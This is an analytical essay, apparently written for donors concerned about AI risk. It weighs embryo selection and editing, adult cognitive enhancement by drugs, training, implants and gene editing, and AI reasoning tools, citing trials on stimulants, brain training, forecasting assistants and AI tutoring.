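The only well-known births after embryo editing happened in China, where He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had altered one gene in twin girls to protect them from HIV. The edits did not match the natural variant he was trying to copy, and at least one girl seemed to have both edited and unedited cells. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2020, American researchers who cut a gene in human embryos found that many of the embryos lost a large part or all of the chromosome. Newer tools change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, which should reduce this danger.

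Several American companies now want to try again. Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether editing embryos could safely prevent inherited disease. Manhattan Genomics has a similar aim. Bootstrap Bio has been more open about wanting to eventually improve traits in healthy children. Preventing a disease caused by one gene takes one edit, so success would prove little about whether hundreds of edits could safely raise intelligence. It would still help to establish the safety tests and medical expertise that any larger project would need.

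The law generally restricts editing embryos more than selecting them. American clinics may offer embryo scores for IQ, and Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* calls the field dangerously underregulated. British clinics may test embryos only for approved serious conditions. At least 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering applications for trials that would do so. Benson-Tilsen expects legal barriers to fall as researchers prove the techniques safe and effective, but researchers cannot prove them safe in people without permission to run trials.

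### Why Benson-Tilsen ranks this route first

He first argues that researchers can already learn which genes are linked to intelligence by studying living people, whereas someone inventing a treatment for adult brains must try it, wait perhaps a year and measure the result. Much of the remaining work for reprogenetics is stem cell biology, which scientists can test quickly and partly in animals. Adult enhancement is harder to test in animals because no measure of animal intelligence applies well to humans. A single cell is also easier to alter than billions of mature brain cells behind a skull.

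He also argues that genetics, fertility medicine and stem cell research are all advancing without help from donors worried about AI. Parents want healthy children, and the techniques for lowering disease risk are nearly the same as those for raising intelligence. IVF patients are already a group of potential users. He wants very large numbers of augmented people because no one knows how to increase wisdom or persistence directly. If enough people have exceptional intelligence, some should have those qualities by chance.

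The argument about demand is the strongest, since it means a donor could concentrate on the few steps that companies neglect. The argument about evidence is weaker, because studies of living people can identify helpful variants but can't show that a genome far outside the natural range will produce a healthy adult, or that a laboratory has set all the chemical marks correctly. Researchers could find that out only by following the children, and some faults might take decades to appear. Benson-Tilsen's claim that reprogenetics needs no complete trial before use therefore understates how long it would take.

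Benson-Tilsen is also vague about the cost. Once scientists can induce meiosis in cells grown in a dish, he thinks repeated selection could produce one suitable genome for very roughly $100,000 in a few months. That excludes the research needed to make the genome usable. He jokes that he made up the numbers in his table comparing the different methods, and his example of finishing in 40 years instead of 50 is only an illustration. A donor cannot calculate a return from figures this loose. He instead argues that the field is neglected, asking whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up augmentation. That is a good question, but the third person in a field has little effect if overcoming the main obstacle takes a billion dollars.

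### Objections and replies

Most of the people in the genetic databases have European ancestry, and scores predict less well for everyone else. Kirkegaard says in *A new polygenic score for intelligence* that Herasight's score keeps 64% of its strength among Black Americans. He strongly advocates embryo selection, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If the 64% refers to the correlation, the gain with ten embryos falls from about 7 points to under 5. Larger databases from other populations would reduce this gap and also be useful for medicine.

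A related objection is that even an accurate score reflects the conditions of an earlier generation. NDTV's *Want A Tall, Smart Child*, an article by researchers who evaluated the tests, notes that the scores come from people now in their fifties and sixties, who grew up with different schools, food and technology. The researchers expect a gain of perhaps a few IQ points and warn that choosing embryos for educational success might raise the risk of bipolar disorder, because some variants affect both.

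Benson-Tilsen considers a general reason, which he calls Algernon's law, to expect such side effects. If a simple genetic change would have made people more intelligent without drawbacks, evolution would probably have spread it already. He replies that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that used more energy was a danger during a famine but is hardly a problem for someone with plenty of food. Evolution also favoured having many surviving children, which is not the same as being good at solving problems.

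Herasight's data partly support him. Among British siblings, the one with the higher score tended to have more education, a higher household income and slightly better health, and was a little less prone to anxiety and low mood. These results are reassuring about a gain of 5 points. But a sample of 4,642 pairs could easily miss a change in the risk of a rare illness, and it includes nobody who resembles a child produced by ten standard deviations of selection.

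Safety is a much larger problem for the stronger techniques. With embryo selection, parents choose among children they could have had anyway, but editing or stem-cell methods could cause new defects, some of which people would pass on to their own children. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that a child cannot consent to that risk, but replies that the same techniques could make the child exceptionally healthy. That would be a good answer if the techniques worked reliably, but the first children would face the risk before anyone knew whether the techniques were reliable.

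Professional bodies object even to selection. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. The bioethicist Jim Tabery says in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* that such groups discourage choosing traits because the science is unproven. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, responds that parents should have as much genetic information as possible. His argument has some force for couples who already have several embryos and understand that the expected gain is small, but less for a woman who goes through another round of egg collection because an advertisement led her to expect 14 points.

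Rich parents would benefit first. Basile (2024), in *Increase a baby’s IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo*, reports that another company, Heliospect Genomics, charged $50,000 to test 100 embryos. Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* warns that such prices could lead to the genetic enhancement of a ruling class. Private schools and inherited money probably do more to preserve advantage than today's IQ gains would. If the gain were 50 points, the worry would be serious, and a later fall in prices would not help children born before it. Governments could pay for access, as some already do for IVF.

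The geneticist writing in Truthout also argues that ranking embryos revives eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who is born. States that adopted eugenics in the twentieth century sterilised hundreds of thousands of people, and Nazi Germany murdered many of those it judged unfit. She adds that choosing "better" embryos requires a standard of a good life that devalues disabled people. *The effective altruist case for using genetic enhancement* replies that parents' voluntary choices are not morally comparable to those crimes, and that banning the technology would itself be reproductive coercion.

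Parental consent answers the charge of state coercion, but it does not remove social pressure, such as from a school or an insurer that treats unscreened children as their parents' mistake. Funding reprogenetics to reduce AI risk adds a further difficulty, because the donors want the children for a purpose. Nobody could oblige the children to work on alignment, but adults might bring them up to feel that they should. A programme could reduce this pressure by leaving every choice of traits to the parents and never recruiting the children, but this would make its effect on AI risk less certain.

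### The wait after the science works

A couple who choose an embryo in 2027 will have a child who turns 22 in about 2050. The stronger methods would take longer. If scientists solved the epigenomic problem by 2036, the first babies might be born in 2037 and turn 22 in 2059. Regulators would probably want to observe a small group for some years before allowing thousands more. With a five-year trial, the first large group would turn 22 in about 2064. Even by the Forecasting Research Institute experts' forecasts, AGI will probably have arrived by then.

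## Enhancing adults with drugs, brain training, implants and gene editing

A method that worked on adults would avoid the twenty-year wait for children to grow up. Adults can also consent to the risks. Donors could offer the method to people who already work on alignment, and these people may not need as large a gain. An extra 30 IQ points would take an average adult to 130, which about 1 person in 44 exceeds. The same gain would take a researcher from 145 to 175, which only about 1 person in 3.5 million exceeds.

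The drugs, supplements, brain training and electrical stimulation available now give healthy adults little or no gain in intelligence. Implants that link distant parts of the brain, or edits to the genes of brain cells, might give large gains, but nobody has made either work for this purpose.

### Stimulants and modafinil

Healthy people who want a drug to sharpen their thinking mostly use modafinil, which keeps people with narcolepsy awake, or methylphenidate (Ritalin) or amphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took a drug or a placebo and then did tests of memory, attention or self-control.

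| Drug | Average gain, in standard deviations | Equivalent in IQ points | Largest gain on one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 | 1.8 | 0.28, updating information held in memory |
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | 3.2 | 0.43, recall |
| Amphetamine | No effect found | None | None |

The IQ column is only for comparison, since the participants did not take IQ tests and the gains came from single doses. The averages are uncertain because Roberts and colleagues requested missing data from 23 other studies but did not get it. But other reviews found similarly small effects. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) put modafinil's benefit at 0.10 standard deviations across 19 trials, with no significant difference between 100 mg and 200 mg. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) found small gains from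 stimulants across 48 studies. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on any of its many measures.

Most of these studies used short, simple tests. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder one, the knapsack problem. The player sees a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and must find the most valuable combination a bag can carry. In easy versions, the player can solve the problem by repeatedly taking the item with the most value for its weight, but harder versions require a systematic search.

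Forty adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took a different treatment at each session, in varying order and without knowing which it was: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. At each session they attempted eight problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt.

People worked harder on the drugs. They spent about 29 seconds longer on a problem with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and moved six or seven more items in and out of the bag. Modafinil's effects on effort were smaller and not statistically significant. The extra work did not improve results. Participants found the best answer about half the time, with no significant difference between the drugs and the placebo, and the average value they packed fell slightly on the drugs. Each move also gained them less, and the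 drop was about the same as if the problem had been 1.5 points harder on a 0-to-4 difficulty scale. Their first full bag had less in common with the best one, which suggests they were searching more randomly.

People whose moves were the most productive on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while the least productive tended to rise above it. If research works the same way, stimulants would do the most harm to the people alignment donors would most want to enhance. This part of the result is less certain, because 40 people are too few to measure individual differences well. People who did relatively well on methylphenidate also tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, which is odd because the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways.

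*Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* reports a more favourable trial, in which modafinil helped healthy volunteers most on the hardest stages of planning and memory tests. Both results may be right, since a six-move planning puzzle requires less searching than a knapsack problem. Alignment research is probably more like the knapsack problem, because a researcher can spend years working hard on the wrong approach.

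### Creatine, sleep and exercise

Creatine, a supplement popular with athletes, helps muscle and brain cells recycle energy. An early trial of 45 young vegetarians suggested that it raised scores on reasoning and memory tests by about one standard deviation. In *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance*, Sandkühler, Kersting and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 123 adults, who took 5 grams a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six. The gains were equivalent to 1 IQ point in reasoning and 2.5 in memory for digits, and neither was statistically significant.

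*The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 trials. *Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging* reports that a meta-analysis of 16 trials found better memory but no significant gain in overall cognition. When a creatine manufacturer asked European regulators for permission to advertise a mental benefit, the regulators' expert panel rejected the evidence. One of the panel's reasons, given in *Creatine and improvement in cognitive function* (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, 2024), was that Xu and colleagues had counted the same participants more than once.

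Reviews of exercise disagree more sharply. *Effectiveness of exercise for improving cognition, memory and executive function* (2025) drew on 2,724 trials in people of all ages and states of health and found a gain of 0.42 standard deviations in general cognition. *An umbrella review of randomized control trials* (Ciria, Román-Caballero and Vadillo, 2023) is the better guide for healthy researchers because it looked only at healthy people. It found a gain of 0.22, which fell to 0.13 after adjustment for differences at the start and for what the comparison group did, and to 0.05 after correction for publication bias. The last figure is less than one IQ point, and its confidence interval includes zero.

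Sleep has a larger effect, but mainly because losing it does damage. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* found that going without sleep before learning something lowered later memory by 0.62 standard deviations, about five times the average benefit of modafinil. A good night's sleep therefore probably helps a tired researcher more than any of these drugs, but it only restores ability they already had. Donors can add little here because sleep is free.

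### Brain training and the problem of transfer

Nearly everyone who practises a mental task gets better at it. Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks, such as remembering letters after training with digits, and far transfer is improvement on quite different ones, such as reasoning about a new problem. Brain training would help alignment research only if it produced far transfer.

The evidence for far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those practised, is poor. Owen and colleagues (2010) had 11,430 people practise online several times a week for six weeks. They improved on every task they practised, but not on other tests of reasoning and memory, even closely related ones. Sala and colleagues (2019) combined earlier meta-analyses and found that far transfer fell to about zero after they allowed for placebo effects and publication bias.

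The best case for brain training comes from the ACTIVE trial. *Testing the Effects of Cognitive Training on Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (Rebok, Clay and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest randomised trial of cognitive training. The trial enrolled 2,802 healthy Americans with an average age of 74 and assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to no training. Each training group had ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks, and some people had booster sessions about one and three years later, according to *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors*. Speed training taught people to find and identify objects that appeared on a screen for shorter and shorter times.

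Ten years after speed training, 71% of the people who had it were still at or above their original level on speed tests, compared with 49% of the untrained group, according to *Enhancing Cognitive Function in Older Adults through Processing Speed Training*. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* cites further benefits in daily life, including 48% fewer at-fault car crashes among trained drivers. It also cites a 29% to 48% lower rate of dementia over ten years, depending on how many hours people had trained.

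In February 2026 the trial's researchers published 20 years of dementia diagnoses from public insurance records. About 40% of the people who had speed training with boosters were diagnosed, compared with 49% of the untrained group. After the researchers allowed for how long people lived, the trained group's rate was about 25% lower. Training in memory or reasoning made no clear difference, and neither did speed training without boosters.

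That would be an excellent result for about twenty hours of training, if the training caused it. But the researchers offered boosters only to people who had finished at least eight of the first ten sessions. Those people were probably healthier and more organised than average, so comparing them with the whole untrained group may exaggerate the benefit. The trial also measured whether people in their seventies avoided dementia, which is different from making a healthy scientist better at solving new problems. Training could still help some older researchers keep working.

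### Electrical and magnetic stimulation

Some researchers pass a weak current through electrodes on the scalp, hoping to make brain cells fire more readily or in a better rhythm. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) combined studies of healthy adults who had one session of steady current and found no reliable effect on any of the mental abilities they examined. Critics objected that the analysis left out many studies and combined others too coarsely.

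Alternating current, which pushes brain activity towards a chosen rhythm, has produced better results. Grover and colleagues (2023) combined 102 studies of nearly 2,900 people, including older people and psychiatric patients, and found modest to moderate improvements. Many of the studies were small, so the average probably overstates the effect for healthy adults.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen is unsure about magnetic stimulation, which uses pulses from a coil held near the head. He suggests that it might remove an inhibition or break an unhelpful habit of thought, but doubts that it would raise a person's best performance, because people sometimes reach their peak without help. A reliable method would still be worth having, since a researcher who reached that peak twice as often might solve more problems.

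### What brain implants can do now

A brain implant records electrical signals from neurons, and a computer learns which patterns accompany which intended movements. Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first device in a person in January 2024. A robot sews flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. The first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, learned to move a cursor by thought well enough to play chess and video games. Many of the threads later slipped out of place. Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials.

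Its rivals accept weaker signals in return for less invasive surgery. Synchron passes a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a vein to rest beside the motor cortex, so surgeons do not have to open the skull. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface, and American regulators have allowed it to stay there for up to 30 days. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million. It hopes to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, but it began as a research project and had no device ready for patients.

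Engineers measure the speed of these devices in bits per second, where one bit is one yes-or-no choice. Arbaugh reached about 8 bits per second with a cursor, close to the 10 or so that Neuralink's engineers manage with a mouse. Speech implants are also improving. In 2024, researchers in California reported that 256 electrodes let a man with motor neurone disease produce about 32 words a minute with 97% accuracy, compared with around 150 words a minute in ordinary conversation.

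### Why restoring movement differs from improving thought

These implants repair a broken connection. A paralysed person still intends to move, and researchers can check whether the computer has read that intention correctly by asking the person to aim at a target. But nobody knows what signal would make a person reason better, or where to send it. Benson-Tilsen regards this as the main obstacle, because programmers do not know how to process information in a way that neurons could use.

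A faster connection to a computer would also do little for a healthy person. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people's actions convey only about 10 bits of information per second, even in fast, skilled activities such as typing, although their senses take in vastly more. If thinking is that slow, research is limited by how fast scientists have ideas, and those who can already type would gain little from an implant that sends their ideas to a computer.

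Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting parts of the brain to one another. Long-distance wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. He infers that these connections are important for intelligence, so adding more might increase it. He thinks this would take more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Connecting two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many, so it could be possible sooner, but he doubts it would greatly improve their ability to solve philosophical problems.

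The comparison with rodents justifies experiments, but it is weak evidence that artificial connections would help. Human brains are also thousands of times larger than a mouse's and need more wiring just to span the distance. A better early test would be to add a few thousand connections between two brain areas in patients who already need implants, and see whether the patients learn to use them.

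### Editing the genes of adult brain cells

Gene editing in adults would use the same genetic studies that companies use to score embryos. Scientists would pick variants linked to higher intelligence and edit them into brain cells. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, a 2023 online post, made the optimistic case.

The first problem with editing genes in an adult brain is delivering the editing tools to enough of its roughly 86 billion neurons. The lining of the brain's blood vessels keeps out most large molecules. The virus that gene therapists use most often is too small to carry many of the newer editing tools whole, and the immune system often blocks a second dose. Tiny droplets of fat can carry more, but most end up in the liver, where American doctors needed them in 2025 to give a baby with a rare liver disease a custom gene edit. Surgeons can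 inject a gene therapy directly into the brain, as they do for one rare childhood disorder, but it reaches only a small region.

The second problem is that many of the variants may take effect before adulthood. Some genes affect intelligence by guiding how brain cells multiply, move and connect in the womb and early childhood. Changing one of these genes at 40 would be too late to affect that process. By adulthood, the brain has also removed many connections and made others harder to change. Benson-Tilsen adds that a growing brain can compensate for a change in one gene because its development tends to correct errors, whereas an adult brain is less able to adapt.

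Both problems increase the number of edits a person would need. If each edit in an embryo added a fifth of an IQ point, as in the earlier example, a gain of 30 points would take 150 edits. Suppose only half of each variant's effect comes from its activity in adulthood, and the editors reach 40% of the brain's cells. If the gain falls in proportion, each edit in an adult would add 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04 points, and 30 points would take 750 edits.

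Mistakes would then be very hard to avoid. Even if only one edit in 10,000 caused serious damage, about 7% of the edited neurons, or some 2.5 billion cells, would contain at least one damaging error. Scientists could not discard these cells the way they could discard faulty stem cells in a dish. Mature neurons do not divide, which makes cancer less likely, but a faulty cell could still die or disrupt its neighbours.

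Despite all this, Benson-Tilsen gives an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That is far below the gain he wants from reprogenetics but would still count as strong augmentation. A gain of 45 points would raise someone's IQ from 145 to 190, close to the 205 he says alignment requires. If his ceiling is realistic, adult editing is therefore more attractive than he suggests, but no experiment on people supports that ceiling yet.

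Researchers could reduce the uncertainty without editing anyone's brain by testing brain tissue, removed during surgery or donated after death, to see which of the relevant genes are still active in adults. If most are inactive, funders could drop the idea before spending much on it. Active genes would be encouraging, though they might matter less in an adult than they did in a child.

Benson-Tilsen also lists ways to change adult brains without editing their genes. Signalling molecules might restore some of a child's capacity to learn, but he has not studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. Surgeons might transplant more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons, about 0.1% of the number in the brain. Researchers have integrated clusters of human neurons into rodent brains, but transplanted neurons might not form useful connections in a person.

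The most radical option is to scan a brain and simulate it on a computer, where engineers could speed up the simulation and try to improve it. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would take longer than reprogenetics and be much more dangerous. A partial success could help people build AGI, and the simulated mind might have distorted values.

### Would adult methods be faster?

Benson-Tilsen agrees that a quick adult method would be better than reprogenetics, but he expects adult methods to take decades too. Nobody knows which change would make an adult much more intelligent, so researchers would have to try many. Each attempt might take months or years to develop, and researchers would then have to wait to see its effect, since a person may need time to learn new ways of thinking. With little money available, they would have to run most experiments one after another.

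Whether that last step is right depends on how much the experiments build on one another. Suppose each experiment takes two years and has a 5% chance of finding a method that works. Running one at a time would take 40 years on average. Running ten at once would give a 40% chance of success in each two-year round, for an average wait of five years. The average number of experiments would rise from about 20 to 25, so the research would cost about a quarter more. But if success requires ten discoveries, each building on the last, the research will take at least 20 years however many teams take part.

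Implants probably need that kind of sequence, since engineers must increase the number of electrodes, keep them working for years and learn what signals to send. Drugs and signalling molecules seem more like separate options that different teams could test at the same time. Benson-Tilsen accepts that money matters, and says he would probably leave reprogenetics for a project to enhance adults if it were as large as the Manhattan Project.

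His complaint that each experiment would yield little data is weaker. To have a good chance of detecting a gain of *d* standard deviations, a simple trial needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. A gain of 3 IQ points is 0.2 standard deviations, so the trial needs about 400 people per group. A gain of 30 points is two standard deviations, so a handful of people per group would be enough. Strong augmentation would therefore be easy to recognise. But a first version that added only 3 points would look like a failure in any small trial, and researchers might abandon a method they could have improved.

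He also says that adult methods lack the large market that reprogenetics has because people want healthy babies. This may be true of gene editing for healthy adults, but it doesn't describe implants well. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025, and Merge Labs started with $250 million. Their combined total is 30 times what Preventive, a company working on embryo editing, said it had raised.

It is less certain what those companies can build with the money. Stevenson and Kording (2011) found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, it would take about 70 years to go from 1,000 connections to a million. Neuralink's published plan was much faster, with 3,000 electrodes in 2026 and more than 25,000 in 2028. At that pace, it would reach a million in the early 2030s, but the plan is a company's ambition. The devices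 would also have to avoid killing neurons and give people a reason to want a million connections.

An adult method can be as good a bet for a donor as reprogenetics even if it is less likely to work, because finishing sooner makes it more likely to be ready before AGI arrives. If AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, and both methods would be equally useful once ready, an adult method that finishes *D* years sooner is an equally good bet when its chance of working is (1 − *h*)^*D* times that of reprogenetics.

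| Yearly chance of AGI | Adult method ready 10 years sooner | Adult method ready 20 years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |

For example, if reprogenetics has a 50% chance of working and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, an adult method that would be ready 20 years sooner needs only a 6% chance of working to match it. People who expect AGI soon should therefore prefer adult methods, even if they agree with Benson-Tilsen that each one will probably fail. If he is right that adult research would take as long as raising a generation of children, adult methods lose this advantage.

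His estimate of decades is reasonable for today's small budgets, but he has no firm basis for it, and the implant companies may prove it wrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant round is too small to pay for a serious programme of human trials, but it could pay for studies of which genes stay active in adult brains, better reasoning tests that people cannot beat by practising, and detailed plans of what an implant would have to do to improve thought. Benson-Tilsen helps recommend grants in that round and says he would welcome evidence that changes his mind.

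## Software that helps people think, and software that weakens thinking

New software reaches adults within months, and hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots every week. So researchers have been able to test software on thousands of people, which nobody can yet do with edited embryos or thought-enhancing implants.

A tool can improve people's results while they use it, change how well they later do the same task without it, and change how well they judge what to believe or do, including whether to trust the tool. For example, a driver with satellite navigation usually reaches an unfamiliar address sooner, may learn less about the streets, and may or may not notice when the route leads to a closed bridge.

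A tool can improve someone's output while weakening their skill or judgement. Losing a skill does little harm if the tool always works, which is why few people worry about long division. But someone who supervises an AI system has to notice when it is wrong, so giving them such a tool could raise the risk from AI.

### The tools Forethought wants built early

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a Forethought paper, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that some uses of AI would lower existential risk and that people worried about the risk should speed up their development. Some of these tools would help people see what is coming, such as AI forecasters, fact-checkers that also rate the reliability of other sources, and systems that help with hard moral questions. Others would help rivals reach agreements. An AI negotiator could search thousands of possible deals and handle each side's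 secrets without revealing them, and an AI inspector could check that a country was keeping to a treaty without revealing what else it saw. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also want AI to do alignment research, secure AI companies' computers against theft, and watch for dangerous viruses.

The Future of Life Foundation, which supported Cotton-Barratt's work, has also funded fellows to build tools of this kind, under the name "AI for human reasoning". Supporters of this work advise first choosing a kind of reasoning that people do badly and an audience that is either very large or unusually influential, and only then asking what software would help, which may involve little AI.

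A donor could speed up a tool's development or adoption. AI models improve fastest on tasks with good data and a clear score, so a donor could pay for a collection of documented decision-making errors, or a benchmark for negotiation. Where the AI is already good enough, the donor might fund a better interface or help prepare a government department to use it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also want AI companies to reserve computing power for these uses as AI takes over more research. This work is attractive partly because a single group can do much of it alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires many parties to agree.

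They guess that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now, and perhaps more than half later, but they give no calculation for either figure. They also acknowledge that some tools could do harm. Software that helps two governments agree to slow down AI could also help a small clique seize power. Software that makes promises binding could make threats binding too, or commit humanity to a choice before it understands the consequences.

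### Why a few months could matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think donors could realistically bring important tools forward by a few weeks or months for the most profitable uses and by many months or even years for neglected ones, but not by decades. This could still matter, because AI changes so quickly. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model six months out of date can complete tasks only about a third as long as the newest one can, which limits any tool built on it.

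A small head start could also decide whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it is meant to address. Suppose forecasters expect a tool for verifying AI treaties to arrive three months after the AI capability that makes a treaty urgent, with a standard deviation of 12 months. The tool then has a 40% chance of coming first. Speeding it up by six months raises the chance to 60%, and by one month to 43%. If they instead expect the tool to be two years late, a six-month gain raises the chance only from 2% to 7%. Donors should therefore look for tools likely to arrive at about the same time as the danger.

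Bringing a tool forward by six months raises its chance of arriving in time by 20 percentage points, far more than a ten-year head start adds to the chance that augmented children grow up before AGI arrives. But a single tool that arrives in time would achieve less than augmented children would. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 30% and a treaty-verification tool would remove a hundredth of it. Bringing the tool forward by six months then lowers the risk by 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.06 percentage points. That is more than the 0.02 points from the ten-year head start under Brendan Halstead's forecast, but less than the 0.5 points under the Forecasting Research Institute's. The hundredth is a guess, and the tool's estimated benefit is proportional to it.

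People also have to adopt the tool. Building it six months sooner won't help a foreign ministry that takes two years to approve new software, unless someone starts the approval process early.

### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasting has some of the best experimental evidence of the uses on Forethought's list. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues analysed forecasts that 991 people made in November 2023. They predicted six numbers for the end of December, such as the dollar–rouble exchange rate and how many migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe that month. Everyone could consult a chatbot. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, instructed to follow the habits of the best human forecasters. Another group used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group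 used a much weaker model that did not give forecasts.

Compared with the control group, the average error was 24% smaller with the well-instructed assistant and 28% smaller with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly influenced this result. Without it, the well-instructed assistant cut errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, though the researchers ran that comparison only after seeing the data.

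Surprisingly, even bad advice can help. When the researchers asked the biased assistant for its own forecasts, it overestimated the number of migrants almost sixfold, and its users were hardly more accurate on that question than the control group. It also overestimated the number of commercial flights in operation by 46%, but its users forecast flights far more accurately than the control group did. Many people probably had no idea what size of number to expect, so even a poor estimate kept them from guessing wildly. An expert who already knew the rough size would gain less.

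The improvement is larger than the 6% to 12% that an hour of forecasting training produced in the Good Judgment Project, although the two experiments measured accuracy differently. The training improved people's own forecasting, whereas Schoenegger and colleagues did not test how well their participants forecast after they stopped using the assistant. AI models have improved greatly since 2023. If an assistant becomes more accurate than its user, the user's main task will be deciding when to overrule it.

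### What people can do without the tool

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the best-known trial of lasting effects, which involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. About fifty classes practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, some with only their books and notes, some with a chatbot resembling ordinary ChatGPT, and some with a chatbot designed to protect learning. The pupils then took an exam without help.

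In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice scores by 48%, and one designed to protect learning raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. The protective chatbot largely avoided this harm, but *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that pupils who used this chatbot did no better in the exam than classmates with a textbook.

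In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in adults after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, across three experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, 354 Americans worked through 12 fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

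Part of that gap may exist because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but kept weak participants who had got their answers from the AI. The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. The gap shrank, to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

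How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who chose each approach. They are also unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in 15 minutes. Some had probably stopped trying, since correct answers earned no extra money, and the control group had had more practice.

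Other trials of AI tutors have had better results. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports that college students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), Fischer, Rau and Rilke tested 334 university students who were preparing for an exam and would be rewarded for good results. In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (2025), Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte offered chatbots to secondary pupils. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools. Stanford SCALE's *Impact*, a list of randomised trials in education, summarises two more trials from 2026. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, a tutor for schools, and Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet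 and colleagues tested a tutor built into a university course.

| Trial | Students | What differed | Effect on scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 at university | AI tutor or textbook only | +0.23 |
| Chung and colleagues | 770 in high school | Personalised or fixed order of problems, all with an AI tutor | +0.15 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Schoolchildren | Access to Khanmigo for a year | +0.06 to +0.08 |
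| Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte | 2,440 in secondary school | Offer of a chatbot tailored to the curriculum | +0.06 |
| Jing Liu and colleagues | University course | AI tutor built into the course | −0.37 |

The Taipei trial tested software that chose each student's next problem based on how the student had been doing. Every student had the AI tutor, so the trial does not compare AI with no AI. According to the Hechinger Report, students with the personalised sequence practised for about an hour per module, twice as long as the others, so the software may have worked mainly by keeping them practising. The university tutor in the last row instead reduced effort, with students participating much less in the course's online system. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte found that their tailored chatbot raised the share of modules pupils completed by 9.7 percentage points, while a generic one lowered it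 by 5.

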